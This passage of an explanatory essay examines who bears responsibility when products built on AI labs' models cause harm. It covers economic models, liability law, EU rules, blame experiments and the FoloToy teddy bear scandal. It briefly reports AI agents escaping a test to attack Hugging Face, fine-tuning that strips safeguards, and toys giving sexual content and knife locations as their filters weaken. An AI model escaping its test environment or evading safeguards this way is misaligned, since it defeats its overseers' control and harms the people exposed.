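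The provider knows that the firms will do this. Each unit it adds saves every firm some data, which makes the model more valuable to them and lets the provider charge more. But it has already spent the money by the time it bargains, so it recovers only part of the saving. As long as the firms are still adding data of their own, and they pay by subscription, the provider chooses

n = (m × φ × ρ × λ ÷ λₚ)^(1 ÷ (1 − ρ))

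where m is the number of firms, φ is the provider's share of the gains from each deal, and λₚ is the price of a unit of the provider's data. If the firms and the provider acted together to make the most total profit, φ would drop out of the formula, because it wouldn't matter who received the gains.

Consider an example with ten firms, equal bargaining power (φ = 0.5), equal data prices and ρ = 0.5. The provider chooses (10 × 0.5 × 0.5)² = 6.25. The joint optimum is (10 × 0.5)² = 25, provided the firms' own target is above 5. In this example, that target is 10 and each unit of data costs 1. The model's basic level of safety counts as the provider's first unit and costs nothing.

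| | What the provider chooses | Joint optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's level | 6.25 | 25 |
| What that is worth to each firm | 2.5 | 5 |
| What each firm adds | 7.5 | 5 |
| Safety of each product | 10 | 10 |
| Total cost of the data | 80.25 | 74 |

Raising its spending from 6.25 to 25 would cost the provider another 18.75. The ten firms together would save 25, but the provider would get back only half of that, 12.5, in higher fees. So it stops at 6.25, even though the provider and the firms would be better off overall if it spent 25.

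How providers charge also matters. A token fee makes each extra sale more expensive for the firms, so they use the model less. A subscription avoids this. If the ten firms' products are moderately similar (halfway between unrelated and identical on Tsoy's scale), the provider's level falls from 6.25 to about 4.1 under token fees. Labs charge most business customers by usage, so the lower figure is probably more realistic.

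### Why the products are just as safe

The provider spends a quarter of what it should, but the products are exactly as safe as they would be at the joint optimum, because the firms suffer when their products fail and so make up the shortfall. This duplicated effort costs the industry 6.25, since ten firms separately buy some of the data that the provider could have bought once.

Product safety therefore depends on how much of the harm the firms pay for. Suppose β is 1 and the firms would choose the target of 10 if they paid for all the harm. If they pay for only a quarter of it, their target falls to 5 and accidents double. The provider still invests 6.25, so anyone looking only at its safety budget would see no change. If the firms pay for none of the harm, neither they nor the provider invest anything beyond the model's basic level.

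Competition raises the firms' safety target. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take sales from its rivals, so each firm invests more than would be best for the industry's total profit. With the same ten moderately similar products, the safety level that maximizes total profit is 5, half of what the competing firms choose. But in some cases competition lowers safety overall, because it also leaves firms with less profit to protect.

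A provider with many more customers behaves differently, because it can spread the cost of its data over all of them. With 40 firms in the same example, the provider would reach their target by itself, and they would stop adding data. With 100, its level would be about 184, which is worth 13.6 to each firm, more than they would have bought for themselves. (These figures hold the firms' sensitivity to costs fixed, although it would normally fall in a more crowded market.) Anthropic has thousands of large customers, so this case may be closer to its position than the ten-firm one. Safety still depends on what accidents cost the firms. If they paid for only a quarter of the harm, the total would fall from 13.6 to about 8.5.

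### Fees as a substitute for reputation

People who think reputation still works can use Tsoy's result as a good reply to the accountability argument. The pressure reaches the lab through its prices, even if the public doesn't know the lab's name. If travel agencies lose customers when their chatbots fail, they will pay more for a safer chatbot, and the lab will earn more by making one.

It may not matter which company in the chain gets the blame. In an extension of the model, Tsoy moves part of the cost of accidents from the firms to the provider, and lets the two sides bargain over the firms' safety training as well as the fee. The provider raises its fees to cover the cost, and investment and profits stay the same. On this view, the incentive to be careful weakens when the cost of a harm falls outside the chain, and much less when people blame the wrong company within it.

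In the earlier example, fees can make the safeguard worth buying again. Suppose the chance that somebody notices a failure is still 10%, and whoever gets the blame loses business worth 200. People blame the lab 20% of the time, the software company 70% of the time and nobody the remaining 10%. The lab's own expected loss is then 4 a year and the software company's is 14. If the safeguard prevents both losses and the lab can charge the software company half of what it saves, the safeguard is worth 4 + 7, or 11 a year, to the lab. That is just enough to justify its cost of 10. But if people blame the software company only 10% of the time and nobody 70% of the time, as might happen when the victims are strangers, the safeguard is worth only 5 to the lab, which doesn't buy it.

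A weak point in the reply is that the firms in Tsoy's model know how much the provider has invested before they agree a fee. Cobbe and colleagues say that businesses typically lack such information about a model's training and testing. A buyer that can't tell a safe model from a risky one won't pay extra for the safe one, so the lab has no reason to spend extra on making it safe. Public tests such as Gray Swan's give buyers some of the missing information, but only about the dangers they measure.

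Tsoy argues that competition between providers, or the option of using an open-weight model, forces providers to charge less but leaves their incentive to invest about the same. This assumes that switching is somewhat difficult. If switching were effortless, providers would undercut one another until none made a profit. The assumption seems reasonable given the engineering work that VentureBeat's respondents reported. Firms that do move to an open-weight model get no further safety work from a provider and have to reach their target on their own.

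### Rules, fines and subsidies in the model

Tsoy also calculates the effect of regulation. In the ten-firm example, a rule that every product must reach a safety level of 12 works as intended. The provider stays at 6.25, and each firm raises its own contribution from 7.5 to 9.5.

A rule for the provider alone does less. If an auditor made the provider invest 25, each firm would cut its own contribution from 7.5 to 5, and the products would be no safer. The industry as a whole would save money, but the provider would lose money. To make the products safer, the auditor would have to demand an investment of more than 100. Tsoy warns that a rule that strict could drive the provider out of the market.

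Fines for accidents make the products safer by raising b. If accidents cost the firms four times as much, their target doubles to 20. The effect of subsidies depends on who gets them. Halving the price of the firms' data raises their target from 10 to about 14, although the provider cuts its own level to about 1.6. Halving the price of the provider's data raises its level to 25, but the firms again cut back and the total stays at 10.

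None of these measures lowers safety, unlike weak regulation in an earlier model by Laufer and colleagues. But they can lower profits, which might lead some firms to stop using the AI model. Tsoy also assumes that a regulator can measure how safe a product is and punish every firm that falls short.

### Harm that nobody in the chain pays for

Tsoy's model covers everyday errors that become rarer as a developer adds training data, such as bad advice or offensive language. It leaves out catastrophic risks, such as an AI helping someone build a weapon. A lab would not learn of that kind of failure in advance from a travel agency's complaints.

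The model also assumes that extra safety work never makes a product less useful. That is reasonable for a chatbot that gives bad advice, since customers want fewer mistakes, but less reasonable for misuse, where a safeguard may get in the way of customers who have done nothing wrong. A safeguard that buyers dislike, such as Anthropic's retention of their requests, lowers the fee a lab can charge.

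Tsoy's main measure of welfare adds up the firms' profits, the provider's profits and what consumers gain from the products, but leaves out the harm accidents do to consumers. By that measure, the best target in the ten-firm example is about 9.7, so the firms' choice of 10 looks slightly too high.

An appendix adds the missing harm, which can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that for every dollar an accident costs a firm, consumers suffer another dollar of uncompensated harm, and that safety training can prevent all of it. The best target is then about 13.2, so 10 is too low. If the uncompensated harm is ten dollars for every dollar that falls on the firm, the best target is about 30. Tsoy adds that counting this harm doesn't always justify more safety spending. If training can't prevent much of the harm, it may be better for firms to sell less, whereas a safer product tends to sell more.

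Tsoy applies this to consumers, who can at least stop buying. The pensioner who lost her savings never bought anything from the lab or from the firm whose product the fraudster used. Unless the lab or the firm has to pay for her loss, it won't affect the fee they agree on with each other.

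## The case that law must do what reputation cannot

A court can order a lab to pay a victim who was never its customer. In the earlier example where the victims were strangers, a safeguard costing 10 a year was worth only 5 to the lab. Suppose each failure also costs those strangers 1,000, and the chance of a failure is 10% a year. If the lab expected to pay 5% of their losses, the safeguard would be worth 10 and the lab would break even. If it expected to pay 20%, the safeguard would be worth 25.

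### What a lawsuit adds

In the United States, this job falls mainly to tort law, the rules under which people sue over injuries. A victim who sues for negligence has to show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury. Under strict liability, the company pays for the harm however careful it was. Most legal scholars who write about AI prefer something stricter than negligence, but *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan 2026, Yale Journal on Regulation) defends the negligence standard.

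He objects to strict liability mainly because it ignores the good a model does for people who don't pay for it. Suppose a user asks for code that could repair a computer system or attack one. If the lab must pay for the damage from every attack but earns little from the repairs, it will refuse everyone who asks. A court deciding a negligence case can weigh the benefits against the risk.

Negligence cases also uncover information, because a victim who has to prove carelessness must find out what the company tested, what its staff warned about and what its managers decided. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that the reputational damage from lawsuits deters companies more than the money they lose in court. If so, liability helps partly by giving customers better information.

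Lawsuits can reveal disputes about safety testing that a software company choosing a lab would have trouble learning about any other way. One example is the lawsuit over the death of Adam Raine, a teenager who killed himself after allegedly receiving encouragement from ChatGPT. The complaint alleges that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google release. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly.

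Digging up this evidence is so expensive that a victim with a strong case may settle for a small sum instead. Ramakrishnan therefore wants courts to let a jury infer negligence when a model does something flagrantly wrong, such as encouraging suicide. He concedes that this would give victims less reason to investigate, but thinks it unfair to make them pay for information that benefits everyone else. Their lawyers would still have a reason to investigate because they could win extra damages for especially bad conduct.

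Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar who favours strict liability, argues that a lab can escape liability under negligence law when nobody knew of a precaution that would have worked. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing a dangerous model can itself be negligent, as can selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use. He found no AI company that had answered such a claim by arguing that its model's behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent.

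Neither argument offers much help to the pensioner who sent her savings to a fraudster. Under American negligence law, companies have a duty to take care not to cause purely financial losses only in narrow circumstances. Ramakrishnan would widen that duty by borrowing from criminal law, so that a lab could be liable for carelessly releasing an AI agent that defrauds people. But the pensioner's fraudster was a person who used a model to write letters, so she might still have no claim.

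### Suing the company behind the product

Under US product liability law, every business in the chain that distributes a defective product can be liable to the victim, including the shop that sold it. Courts have justified this partly by arguing that a seller can press the manufacturer to make the product safer. By the same reasoning, an accounting software company that could be held liable for the AI model in its product would press the lab that supplies the model to make it safer.

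*Garcia v. Character Technologies* tested whether a claim could reach past an app's maker to a company that supplied its technology. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her teenage son, who had used the Character.AI chatbot app. The defendants included the app's maker and Google, which she said had contributed technology to the app. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let the main claims proceed, including one that treated Google as the maker of a component. As Ramakrishnan notes, the judge also held that the chatbot was a product. Character.AI and Google agreed to settle this case and four related ones in January 2026, so no jury decided whether Google was responsible.

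The case shows that a company can face a product liability claim over an app that doesn't carry its name. Google was an unusual supplier, though, because it had once employed Character.AI's founders and hired them back in 2024. A lab that only sells API access could argue that it had much less to do with the finished product.

A California law, AB 316, also prevents companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted on its own, though the lab and the software company can still blame each other.

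Product liability also has gaps, because it generally requires someone to have sold or distributed a product. OpenAI, for example, was using its agents internally when they escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence law covers such cases, along with the theft of a poorly guarded model and many open-weight releases.

### Whether to regulate the lab or the company that changes its model

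Lawsuits begin after somebody has suffered harm. Regulation can require precautions beforehand, but lawmakers have to decide which company should take them. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers companies that modify another company's model.

Companies that adapt a lab's model can undo the lab's safety work. Researchers have secretly used OpenAI's own API to fine-tune GPT-4 to follow harmful instructions. Others found that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's safeguards by accident. Modifications can also make a model more capable. In one study cited by Williams and colleagues, most of the techniques improved test scores more than a fivefold increase in training compute would have, and fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

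A rule could require downstream developers to test modified models for new dangers and report incidents. The large number of these developers makes this difficult. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from about 1,000 organisations to 18,000 during 2023. Compliance would burden small firms most, and many would know too little about the original model to judge the risk.

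There are far fewer AI labs than businesses customizing their models, and the labs have more money and expertise. A regulator could make labs build stronger safeguards or limit what customers may change. But a lab can't foresee every modification, and a lab that fears punishment may forbid harmless ones. Williams and colleagues also point out that a regulator with power only over labs might be unable to act when a lab's safeguards fail.

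Lawmakers could instead publish voluntary guidance and clarify how existing tort law applies. This would spare small developers new rules, but might do too little about the risk. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance for everyone, rules requiring labs to plan for modifications, and direct regulation of downstream developers only where those developers can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

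Williams and colleagues found few verifiable cases of actual harm from modified models, perhaps because it is hard to prove that a modification caused the damage. They also leave out companies that use a model unchanged, so their proposals don't settle who should be responsible for many white-label products.

### How European law divides the duties

Most of the EU's rules for AI labs and for the companies that build on their models come from the AI Act. The Product Liability Directive covers compensation for harm.

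| Rule | Who has the duty | What it requires | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model documentation | The lab | Explain the model's abilities and limits to companies building on it | Since August 2025 |
| Disclosure to users | Makers of AI systems that interact with people | Make clear that the user is dealing with AI | Since 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk uses | The system's provider, which may be a downstream developer | Manage risks, control data quality and allow human oversight | From 2 December 2027 or August 2028 |
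| Product liability | Manufacturers, own-brand sellers and component makers | Compensate people for certain harms, even without fault | For products put on the market after 9 December 2026 |

A 2026 amendment set the later dates for high-risk systems. Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the amendment postponed the rules for standalone systems by 16 months but did not change the transparency deadline. The Commission and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026).

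The documentation rule could strengthen reputational pressure, because a software company that knows more about a model can better compare suppliers, though its customers don't have to be given the same information. Under the disclosure rule, the bookkeeper learns that she is using AI, but the software company doesn't have to say whose model it is.

Responsibility for high-risk uses can pass from the original supplier to another company. A company takes on the provider's duties if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or adapts an ordinary AI system for a high-risk purpose. If the accounting software company turned its assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants, it would become the provider. The original supplier would generally have to cooperate and share information, unless it had ruled out high-risk uses. Using the assistant to summarise tax letters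 would not normally trigger these duties.

A company that changes a model can also become the provider of a new general-purpose model, with its own documentation duties. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold for the computing power used in the change at one-third of that used to train the original. If the company can't find out how much the original used, the threshold is one-third of a fixed amount, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ calculations for the most powerful class of models.

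Typical fine-tuning falls far short of that threshold, and the EU's AI Office has said it expects the rules to cover very few downstream developers. This spares small firms, but removing a model's safeguards can take little compute, so a company could make a model much more dangerous and stay far below the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, see a similar problem with using training compute to decide which models to regulate. OpenAI's small o1-mini model outperformed many frontier models at mathematics and coding, yet it would almost certainly have fallen below the compute threshold in a proposed California law. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate companies by size, using a measure such as annual spending on AI research. Such a rule would cover a large lab even when its customers sell its models under their own brands.

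Under the new Product Liability Directive, a company that sells an AI agent under its own brand is liable for injuries even if it was not at fault, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). The directive updates rules from 1985, according to the European Commission's *Liability for defective products*. Software now counts as a product, and a victim can also sue the maker of a defective component, which could be the lab. If no manufacturer or other responsible company in the EU can be found, a distributor can become liable unless it names one, or its own supplier, within a month of a victim's request. This gives businesses a reason to record who supplied what.

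But the directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help the pensioner recover her savings or the bookkeeper's firm recover a late fee. Contracts may not help either. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan leaves its customers to bear losses caused by an AI agent.

A separate AI Liability Directive would have made it easier to prove fault in national courts, but the Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025. Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, interviewed the Italian MEP Brando Benifei about the gaps left by the withdrawal and how hard it is to assign responsibility when several companies are involved. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to revive such rules. One Green member argued that a product that causes harm shouldn't be called innovative,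 and gave the example of an exploding phone charger.

Putting all the responsibility on one company would be simpler, but *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* argues that this would make the company answer for things it neither knew about nor controlled. The paper proposes keeping the business that uses the AI as the main target of regulation, while giving its suppliers duties that match their part in creating the risk. Microsoft, an AI supplier, helped fund the research.

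### How a weak rule can lower safety

A badly placed rule can make products less safe. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a market in which a lab builds an AI system and a specialist company adapts it for sale. Each can spend money on improving safety and performance. Improving either one raises the revenue, which the two companies share.

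One of the paper's examples, scaled up here to whole numbers, shows what can go wrong. Each unit of safety brings in 100, which the two companies split equally. Adding s units costs a company s², so each extra unit costs more than the last. Without regulation, each company adds 25 units, and the product reaches a safety level of 50.

Now suppose a regulator requires the finished product to reach 40, which it already does. The lab can then stop spending on safety, because the specialist will have to add all 40 units itself before it can sell anything.

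| | No rule | Product must reach 40 | Lab must reach 50, product 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety added by the lab | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| Safety added by the specialist | 25 | 40 | 50 |
| Safety of the product | 50 | 40 | 100 |
| Lab's profit from safety | 1,875 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
| Specialist's profit from safety | 1,875 | 400 | 2,500 |

Any minimum between 37.5 and 50 for the product alone has this effect. Strong rules for both companies double the safety level and leave both better off. The companies wouldn't reach that outcome by themselves, because each would save money by doing less than it had promised.

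Laufer and colleagues prove that every version of their model with this kind of cost has some weak rule that backfires, as long as both companies would have invested in safety and performance without regulation. Letting the companies renegotiate how they share revenue didn't remove the problem in simulations. A rule that applies only to the lab doesn't backfire. Tsoy's model gives a different result for weak product rules, because firms that pay for accidents keep to their own safety target.

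A rule can backfire only if the market already rewards safety. If customers pay nothing extra to prevent a particular harm, the lab spends nothing on preventing it and has nothing to cut. The result is therefore more reason to worry about rules on buyer harm than about rules on third-party harm, where reputation has the least effect.

The lab must also be willing to reduce safety for everyone who uses its AI model. That is plausible with one specialist, or with several under the same rule, as in the paper's example with three. A lab with thousands of customers would have less reason to do so because of a rule that covers only a few of them. The paper also assumes that each company's safety work adds to the other's, but in practice fine-tuning can destroy safeguards.

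### Rules that help customers compare

Regulators can also try to make competition between downstream companies work better. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) analyzes a market with one lab and two competing companies that pay to fine-tune the lab's model with their own data. In this market, more fine-tuning makes a better product, and consumers care about quality and price.

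Policies that strengthen price competition, such as requiring clear prices, don't always help consumers. Lower prices leave companies with less to gain from improving their products, so they do less fine-tuning. In the model, these policies help only when computing or data preparation is expensive, while subsidies for computing help only when those costs are low.

In the model, policies that strengthen competition on quality always help consumers. A real example is the US Federal Trade Commission's action against DoNotPay, which had falsely advertised its "robot lawyer" as a substitute for human expertise. Such policies raise the lab's profits but reduce those of the downstream companies, so labs may welcome them more than those companies do.

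For the bookkeeper, this is a reason to support rules that make AI products easier to compare. It has little bearing on the pensioner, because Qian and colleagues measure profits and benefits to consumers, not harm to people outside the market. Their model also doesn't separate safety from quality, and a fraudster may consider an AI model with weak safeguards the better product.

### Liability also needs evidence and money

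Low traceability can defeat a lawsuit just as it defeats a reputational penalty, because a victim who sues still has to link the harm to a company. Even if the law let the pensioner recover lost savings, she would need to show that a model wrote the letter, which lab made the model, and that the lab's carelessness made a difference.

Courts sometimes relax the burden of proof. Women harmed by DES, a drug their mothers had taken during pregnancy, often couldn't discover which company had made the pills. California's Supreme Court let them seek damages from manufacturers according to each company's share of the market. This solution suits AI less well because models differ widely in safety, whereas the pills were essentially the same. A careful lab with many customers would pay for harm caused by its rivals' carelessness.

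Liability can make harm harder to trace. A lab that sells access through its API can keep records of how people use the model. If it publishes the weights instead, victims of a cyberattack may be unable to prove which model the attacker used. Ramakrishnan warns that fear of lawsuits can therefore push a lab towards publishing the weights, which is the riskier option. Such fear can also discourage a lab from testing for dangers or publishing what it finds, because the results might later be used to prove that it knew about the risk. That would leave customers with less information too.

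The defendant also needs enough money to pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a lab with $5 billion in assets choosing among three levels of precaution against a disaster that would cost $200 billion. The last three columns follow from his figures if the lab is strictly liable and can lose no more than its assets.

| Precautions | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected damages the lab pays | Lab's total cost | Expected harm to everyone |
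|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $50 million | $60 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $25 million | $75 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $5 million | $205 million | $200 million |

Basic precautions are cheapest for the lab, even though comprehensive ones are best for society. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence liability gives the lab a better incentive, because taking more care may spare it from paying damages at all. Under his own figures, though, that incentive can be limited. If courts accepted advanced precautions as reasonable, the lab would spend $50 million to avoid an expected total cost of $60 million. If courts demanded comprehensive precautions, the lab would save money by staying with basic ones and risking bankruptcy.

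A lab that has already caused a disaster may become even less careful. If it expects to go bankrupt when the resulting lawsuit ends, it has little to lose by taking further risks that might earn enough to save it.

Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for labs that fail to look for and disclose the harm they cause. He also suggests that directors could be personally liable after a catastrophe if their company had not hired independent evaluators. He doubts that such changes would be enough, and wants laws that make labs investigate dangers in advance and give outsiders the power to check their work. This is a change from 2024, when he argued in the Wall Street Journal that tort law was the best way to regulate AI and that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared. He now thinks such capabilities are emerging.

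## Whether blame reaches the company that made the model

AI labs need less pressure from the law if the public already blames them when a product that another company built on their model fails. Economists have run experiments on whether blame passes through an intermediary, and a few recent scandals provide evidence about AI and cloud companies.

### Experiments on blame

Coffman (2011), in *Intermediation Reduces Punishment (and Reward)*, had 64 people play a game in groups of four. The first player could divide $10 between herself and a second player, who had nothing. Or she could sell a third player the right to divide it. The third player had $5 of his own and couldn't refuse. A fourth player watched, and could then take away as much of the first player's money as he liked.

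When the first player kept all $10, observers took away $5.22 on average. When she sold the right for $10, which left the buyer nothing to share, they took away $4.30, or about 18% less. The second player got nothing either way, and the observers knew who had arranged it. An intermediary can therefore reduce blame even when people know exactly who is responsible.

The effect was modest, and in a variant about taking money, involving a third party made no clear difference to the punishment. Coffman also found that people rewarded charitable giving less when an intermediary was more prominent, so a lab that sells through other companies may get less credit for being careful, as well as less blame when it isn't.

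Coffman's observers could punish only the first player. Bartling and Fischbacher (2012), in *Shifting the Blame*, let people choose whom to punish, and found a much larger effect. In their game, a chooser could give all four players 5 points each, or give 9 each to himself and a partner and 1 each to the other two. He could also hand the decision to the partner, who would gain just as much from the unfair split. One of those other two players could then give up a point to take away up to seven points from the others. In another version, the chooser could let a die decide.

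| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the chooser | Points taken from the partner |
|---|---|---|
| The chooser picked it | 4.27 | 0.75 |
| The chooser handed over the decision and the partner picked it | 1.31 | 3.96 |
| The chooser left the decision to a die | 2.98 | 0.68 |

Choosers seemed to expect this. When nobody could punish, 17% handed over the decision, compared with 56% when punishment was possible. Those who handed it over also earned the most, averaging 5.93 points, against 4.80 for those who chose the fair split and 4.73 for those who chose the unfair one. When groups played ten rounds, losers continued to spare choosers who handed over the decision, and the share of choosers who did so rose from 53% in the first five rounds to 66% in the last five.

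A partner with no power to choose a fair outcome can still draw blame away from the company. Oexl (2013), in *Shifting the Blame to a Powerless Intermediary*, found that people escaped some punishment by handing the decision to someone who could choose only between two unfair splits.

Bartling and Fischbacher propose calculating each player's responsibility as his share of the total rise in the chance of the unfair split. Based on the choices people made, that chance was about 39% at the start, 40% after the chooser handed over the decision, and 100% after the partner picked the unfair split. The chooser therefore caused about 1 point of a 61-point rise, or 2%. He received about a quarter of the two players' combined punishment, so people blamed him more than the measure implies. But the measure predicted punishments better than rival explanations, such as a dislike of unequal outcomes.

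The same calculation suggests when people should blame a lab. Suppose they expect 5% of chatbot toys to be dangerous, and then learn that a lab sold its model to a toymaker that had a 30% chance of producing a dangerous one. If the toy turns out to be dangerous, the probability has risen from 5% to 100%, and the lab's choice of customer accounts for 25 of those 95 points, or about 26%. A lab that sells to anyone who asks should get more of the blame than a lab that checks its customers, provided people find out.

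Selling through another company could reduce the penalty enough that a safeguard is no longer worth buying. In the earlier example, a safeguard cost 10 a year and prevented an expected loss of 18. If the penalty fell by as much as in Coffman's game, the expected loss would be about 15, and the lab would still buy the safeguard. If it fell by as much as in Bartling and Fischbacher's game, the expected loss would be about 5.5, and the lab would not buy the safeguard because it costs more than that.

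Neither game is a close match for a lab's business. Bartling and Fischbacher's players were students in Zurich who could take points from a stranger, whereas an angry customer has to find another supplier. The partner in their game also deliberately chose to be unfair, while a software company that lets a bad answer through may have missed it. People can also resent an attempt to avoid blame. Garofalo and Rott found in *Shifting blame?* that when a spokesperson announced an unfair decision and it was possible to shift blame, people punished both the spokesperson and the decision maker more.

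### Brands and their suppliers

Hartmann and Benoit (2014), in *Chain liability in multitier supply chains?*, ran four survey experiments in which people read about environmental damage linked to a company's supplier. People held the company responsible for what its supplier had done, and those who blamed it more were angrier and more inclined to boycott it. They blamed the company more when the damage was severe, and when the damage resulted from a decision by the supplier's management rather than from one employee's actions. The number of intermediaries between the company and the supplier made no difference.

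Vandenbergh (2025) argues that what customers and employees hold a company responsible for sets a "moral boundary", which can be stricter than the legal one. This could explain why many of the largest corporations hold their suppliers to environmental requirements that go beyond the law.

In these studies, though, the known brand is the buyer, which sells to the public and takes the blame for a supplier that few people have heard of. With AI, the lab is the supplier. If a bank's chatbot gives terrible advice, Hartmann and Benoit's results suggest that customers will blame the bank even if the fault lies in the model. The bank may then put pressure on the lab, but the public's anger affects the lab only indirectly.

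A small software company can sell a white-label assistant that few people have heard of, running on a model that its users can't identify. Hartmann and Benoit found that blame didn't depend on a company's size, but their respondents learned about the company from the survey. Outside a survey, people have to find out that a company was involved before they can blame it.

When the lab is the only famous company involved, its name can attract blame that would otherwise have fallen only on the seller, as happened with an AI teddy bear.

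### FoloToy's teddy bear

In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of three AI toys for children aged 3 to 12. The worst was Kumma, a $99 bear made by the Singapore company FoloToy. Kumma ran by default on OpenAI's GPT-4o, though its owner could choose another model. *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*, an AFP story published by eNCA, reports that when the researchers raised "kink", the bear went into detail and asked about the user's sexual preferences. It also told them where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags.

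Both companies reacted within days. OpenAI said it had suspended FoloToy for breaking its rules, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise anyone under 18. FoloToy had at first promised to withdraw only Kumma, but then stopped selling all its toys, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught Telling Children*. MustShareNews' *S’pore firm’s AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* reports that the toymaker later said it was the only one of the three companies in PIRG's report to suspend sales voluntarily.

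OpenAI hadn't made or sold the toy bear, yet journalists named the company almost immediately and it cut off the customer. Reputational pressure seems to have worked once the problem was public. But an outside group brought it to light, even though OpenAI says it monitors how developers use its models.

Some of the blame also went to the wrong lab. Landymore, in *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives*, reports that the sexual conversations came from GPT-4o, but that the advice about knives, pills and matches came from tests with a model from the French lab Mistral. Yet the headline links OpenAI to the pills and knives. Veltman (2025), in *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, mentions the matches when explaining why OpenAI suspended the toymaker, and doesn't mention Mistral. A reader who wanted to punish the lab behind the advice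 on matches would probably have punished OpenAI instead, by cancelling ChatGPT.

FoloToy resumed selling its toys after what it called "a full week of rigorous review". By then it was hard to tell which lab's model Kumma was using. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among the options in the portal where owners choose Kumma's model. Gizmodo found that FoloToy stated on its website that its toys ran on GPT-4o. That same week, AFP found that the company stated there that Kumma used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance.

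The confusion lasted for months. Landymore's *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* reports that in March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy was still suspended, while FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have made a false claim, opened another account under a different name, or bought access from an unofficial reseller, which might itself have lied about the model. Outsiders couldn't tell which, so they couldn't have been sure which lab to blame if the bear had misbehaved again.

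The toy improved, and Combs reports in *AI toy dangers abound and parents should be vigilant, new report warns* that PIRG acknowledged the changes FoloToy had made after its audit. But PIRG's RJ Cross had called the withdrawal "far from a systemic fix". The suspension applied to only one customer, and OpenAI's models remained in other toys, such as the robot pet Loona.

The scandal over the bear may have hurt OpenAI more through Mattel, the maker of Barbie and a far more valuable customer than FoloToy. Mattel had announced a partnership with OpenAI earlier in 2025, and Combs reports that it delayed its plans after an outcry from child safety groups. Combs doesn't directly link the delay to the bear, and campaigners also objected to AI toys for other reasons, including privacy and children's development.

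Politicians also named the well-known companies. In March 2026, Senators Tammy Duckworth and Kirsten Gillibrand asked the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, to investigate AI toys. Their letter, which Senator Gillibrand's office (2026) published, names OpenAI and Mattel, although Mattel hadn't put an OpenAI toy on sale. It refers to FoloToy only as the manufacturer of "one plush bear".

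### How labs vet toymakers

After the scandal, PIRG tested how easily a toymaker could get access to a lab's model. It signed up as a developer with five labs. Landymore reports that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. PIRG then used three of the platforms to build chatbots that imitated a teddy bear, and each took less than 15 minutes.

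NBC News Clone's *Many AI toys claim to use chatbots meant for adults and teens*, an unofficial rewrite of an NBC News story, says the three platforms were Google's, OpenAI's and Anthropic's. If so, Anthropic's question gave the company more information but didn't stop anyone from building the bear. The rewrite adds that Anthropic's extra rules for products aimed at minors never appeared for developers who signed up as individuals instead of organisations.

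PIRG also found more than 20 toys whose makers claimed to use OpenAI's models, and five whose makers claimed to use Google's, although Google forbids developers to use its models in products for under-18s. Some makers misspelled the names of OpenAI's products or claimed to use both companies' models, so the count may include toys that used neither.

OpenAI told PIRG that its rules apply to every developer and that it runs automated checks to protect minors. But it had also said that the toy companies were responsible for keeping minors safe. A model's maker and the business selling it can then each assume that someone else is dealing with the danger. Many of the developers Widder and Nafus interviewed made that assumption.

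Parents can't easily choose a toy with a safer model. In January 2026, 67 organisations and 42 individuals wrote to six toy companies, including Mattel and FoloToy, to complain that the companies don't say enough about which models they use or how they test their toys (Fairplay, *100+ Experts and Organizations Urge Transparency from AI Toy Companies*, 2026).

A year after the first scandal, similar toys were still on sale. PIRG tested seven for its November 2026 report. Two, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told researchers where to find dangerous objects, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The $120 panda listed ten places to look for knives. The toys' filters became less reliable as conversations went on.

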